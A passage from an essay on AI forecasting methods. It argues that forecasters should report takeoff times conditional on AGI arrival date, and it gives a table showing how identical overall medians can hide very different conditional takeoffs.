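Forecasters should also report takeoff percentiles for different arrival dates. AI Futures Project lists Lifland's adjusted arrival percentiles and his takeoff probabilities separately, which doesn't show how takeoff varies with arrival date. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 25%, conditional on AGI by 2100. That figure averages over arrival dates from the 2020s to the 2090s, so a reader who expects AGI soon can't tell how much higher their own probability should be.

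The next table shows how much this can hide in the simplified model. It gives the median takeoff time for an early and a late arrival at each of the three correlations used before.

| Correlation between distance and gap | AGI after 10 years | AGI after 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 0.75 | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |

All three versions have a median wait of 22.8 years and a median takeoff of 4 years, so readers couldn't tell them apart from those medians alone. But a reader who expects AGI in ten years should expect a takeoff twice as long under the first version as under the last. In a real simulation, few draws have the same arrival date, so the modeller would group draws by arrival date into bands of a few years.

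Separate medians don't describe a single scenario, because each can come from a different run. In a related problem, the *AI 2027* forecasters publicised a graph of AI progress and later acknowledged that it did not closely match their model's typical path in runs where the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. To illustrate a forecast with one story, a modeller should choose an actual draw with the intended arrival date and a takeoff time typical of similar draws, and use all of that draw's inputs.
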